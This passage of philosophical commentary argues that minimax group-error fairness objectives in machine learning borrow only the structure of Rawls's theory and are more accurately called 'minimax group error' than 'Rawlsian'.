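A more modest defence is that these objectives are based on one idea from Rawls, judging an arrangement by its worst-off position, and aren't meant as a theory of justice. Rigobon takes roughly this view. He says he greatly simplifies Rawls and assumes that society already secures basic liberties and fair opportunity, though he adds that systemic inequality gives reason to doubt this assumption.

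Hashimoto and colleagues accept that their argument inherits the criticisms of Rawls, including Harsanyi's, and leave the search for a suitable philosophical framework to future work. They advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice and admissions partly because they see fairness as a question about causes, which a method based only on observed losses can't fully answer. But courts, credit and education are much closer to Rawls's basic institutions than autocomplete is, so they advise against it in some of the areas where the Rawlsian label would be most apt.

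They also borrow Rawls's idea of stability. In their model, a service is stable if badly served users don't leave. Rawls was thinking of people who can't simply leave their society, and he wanted them to support its institutions because they believe those institutions are just. A user may stay with a poor service only because there is no alternative.

The modest defence is reasonable if developers accept that borrowing only the structure doesn't let them cite Rawls's authority as proof that the result is fair. They still have to explain why error is the right thing to measure, why these are the right groups, and why the worst-off group should have absolute priority in this application. "Minimax group error" describes such an objective more accurately than "Rawlsian".

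Rawls's work can still be useful for questions that a loss function doesn't cover. For example, *Fairness in AI systems development* (Westerstrand, 2025) draws on it to consider what ethical development requires beyond compliance with the EU's AI Act.
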